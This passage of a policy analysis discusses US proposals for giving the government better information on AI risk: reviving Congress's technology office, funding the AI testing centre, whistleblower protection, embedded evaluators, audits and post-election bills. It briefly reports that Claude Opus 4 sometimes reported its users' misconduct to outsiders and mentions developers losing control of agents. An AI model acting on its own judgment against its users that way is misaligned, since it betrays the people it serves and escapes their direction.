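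Five House members introduced a bill on 29 October 2026 to revive the OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Four are Democrats, and the fifth is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI. To address old criticisms of the OTA, the bill would let any member request technical help and get an answer within 14 days, and would require a board of lawmakers from both parties to approve the long assessments. The office would publish these assessments and report each year how many requests it had completed for each party, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*.

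The bill specifies no funding. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives the most recent funding request as $6 million, the same amount Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in a year. Experts on leave from universities and companies could fill some of the posts for up to a year. They would bring current knowledge, but some would expect to return to an AI company. The bill calls for measures against such conflicts of interest.

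The most serious objection to reviving the OTA is that it would duplicate the work of the GAO, which already assesses technology. In a study that Congress ordered in 2018, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening the GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a science adviser for Congress. It did not evaluate a revival of the OTA. By contrast, R Street Institute's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes the institute's conclusion that reviving the office would be the easiest way for Congress to improve its knowledge of technology. R Street has a practical point, because Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA and could reopen the office by funding it.

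### What the American proposals would mend

Most reform proposals deal with one or two of the five faults in the president's information.

| Proposal | Fault it would mainly mend | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Give the testing centre a basis in law and more money | Absent | Cost: industry can outbid the government for the same experts |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Absent | Leaks of trade secrets and security details |
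| Place outside evaluators inside the companies | Late | Capture by the companies they work in |
| Require independent audits | Slanted | Delay: models change between audits |
| Revive Congress's technology office | Mistaken | Duplicated work |
| Have a White House working group report regularly to Congress | Disregarded | Duplicated work |

The last proposal can only indirectly help when a president disregards technical advice. No law can make him read a report, but members of Congress who have read it can ask him why he didn't act on it.

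In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, to write the testing centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte believes the centre needs closer to $100 million, and a broader House draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise that amount for three years. In November 2025, Egan and colleagues proposed $59.2 million in a piece for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. Congress would still have to provide any authorised money in a separate spending bill.

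More funding would help the centre hire, though perhaps less than supporters of the idea hope. In the 2025 budget request, the highest salary in the AI evaluation budget of NIST, the centre's parent institute, was $164,000. OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for similar work. Kratsios suggested bringing experts in for limited tours of duty, which would lower the cost, but the experts would then return to companies the centre tests.

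A statute would also make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. Obernolte said in January that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up its own agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. But permanence alone would not have prevented the events of 2026, when one director lost his job within days and the White House told the centre to pause its public reports. To prevent such events, Congress would have to give the director a fixed term or require the centre to publish its results.

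In the CNAS plan, Egan and colleagues proposed that the centre lead the government's work on AI risk and that a working group under the science office and the National Security Council coordinate the agencies. They also proposed emergency plans for likely scenarios, regular exercises with companies, and a review after each serious incident. The Super Intelligence Force now does some of the coordinating, so a second group could duplicate its work. The reviews and exercises would still be new and would cost little.

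Egan and colleagues based their warning that companies would share less over time partly on two cases. Critics attacked Anthropic after it disclosed that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes report its users' misconduct to outsiders, although other developers' models turned out to do the same. A lawyer reportedly advised another developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of the legal risk. Egan and colleagues' fallback, compulsory reporting, would need a legal basis. Biden used the Defense Production Act, but most of it lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed it when the plan appeared.

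Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. A bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the company has broken no law. The risk of leaks depends mostly on who receives the report. It is much lower when an employee goes to a cleared federal official than when they go to a newspaper.

**Evaluators inside companies.** In September Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could watch a model during training, months before a government tester receives it. At OpenAI they might have noticed the warning signs that preceded the July attack.

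American bank regulators already station examiners in the largest banks and rotate them to keep them from growing too close to the staff. But those examiners work for the government and have legal powers. An AI company that invites its own evaluators can choose people it likes, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Inviting evaluators also does little to inform the president unless they may report directly to the government. In June, Amodei had already proposed a stronger measure, mandatory third-party testing (Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

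**Independent audits.** Illinois's SB 315 makes independent audits part of state law, so they don't depend only on the companies' September promise to hire auditors. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have introduced them nationally. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

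GLM-5.2 could have appeared and become outdated in the six months between two audits, so audits are better at checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which change slowly, than at measuring its latest model. Companies also pay their own auditors, as in financial auditing. Licensing reduces this conflict of interest, because auditors who overlook too much can lose their licence.

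Another weakness of state audits as advice to the president is that their findings need not reach Washington. A federal law could fix that, but the version under discussion would also displace some state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's office said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to the same article. Whether officials would learn more depends on whether the federal rules were stronger than the state rules they replaced.

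### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but Trump can still veto their bills. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Reforms that Republicans already support, such as a permanent testing centre, are therefore more likely to succeed than a system of licences.

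Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The version Obernolte supports would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). An official with that power would need reliable information within hours, and a mistaken report could halt a company's work unnecessarily.

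Other Democrats have their own proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report promptly when they lose control of an agent or a critical safeguard fails. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, not yet introduced as a bill, would make executives certify their companies' safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. It would also require high-risk systems to pass tests in government facilities before release, and would fund the authority in charge through charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). As with the industry-funded standards body, relying on fees could make the testers lenient.

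Some changes need no new law. Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans to devote one of its first hearings to AI risks to security and critical infrastructure. In the House, more than two dozen members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus intends to ask its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies what happened and report their answers to Congress. This could get Congress information quickly, but industry contacts will pass on what their companies want known, and the caucus has no laboratory to check it.

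House Democrats also disagree about which committee should do the work. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. The bills for the testing centre and the technology office will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass them before 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
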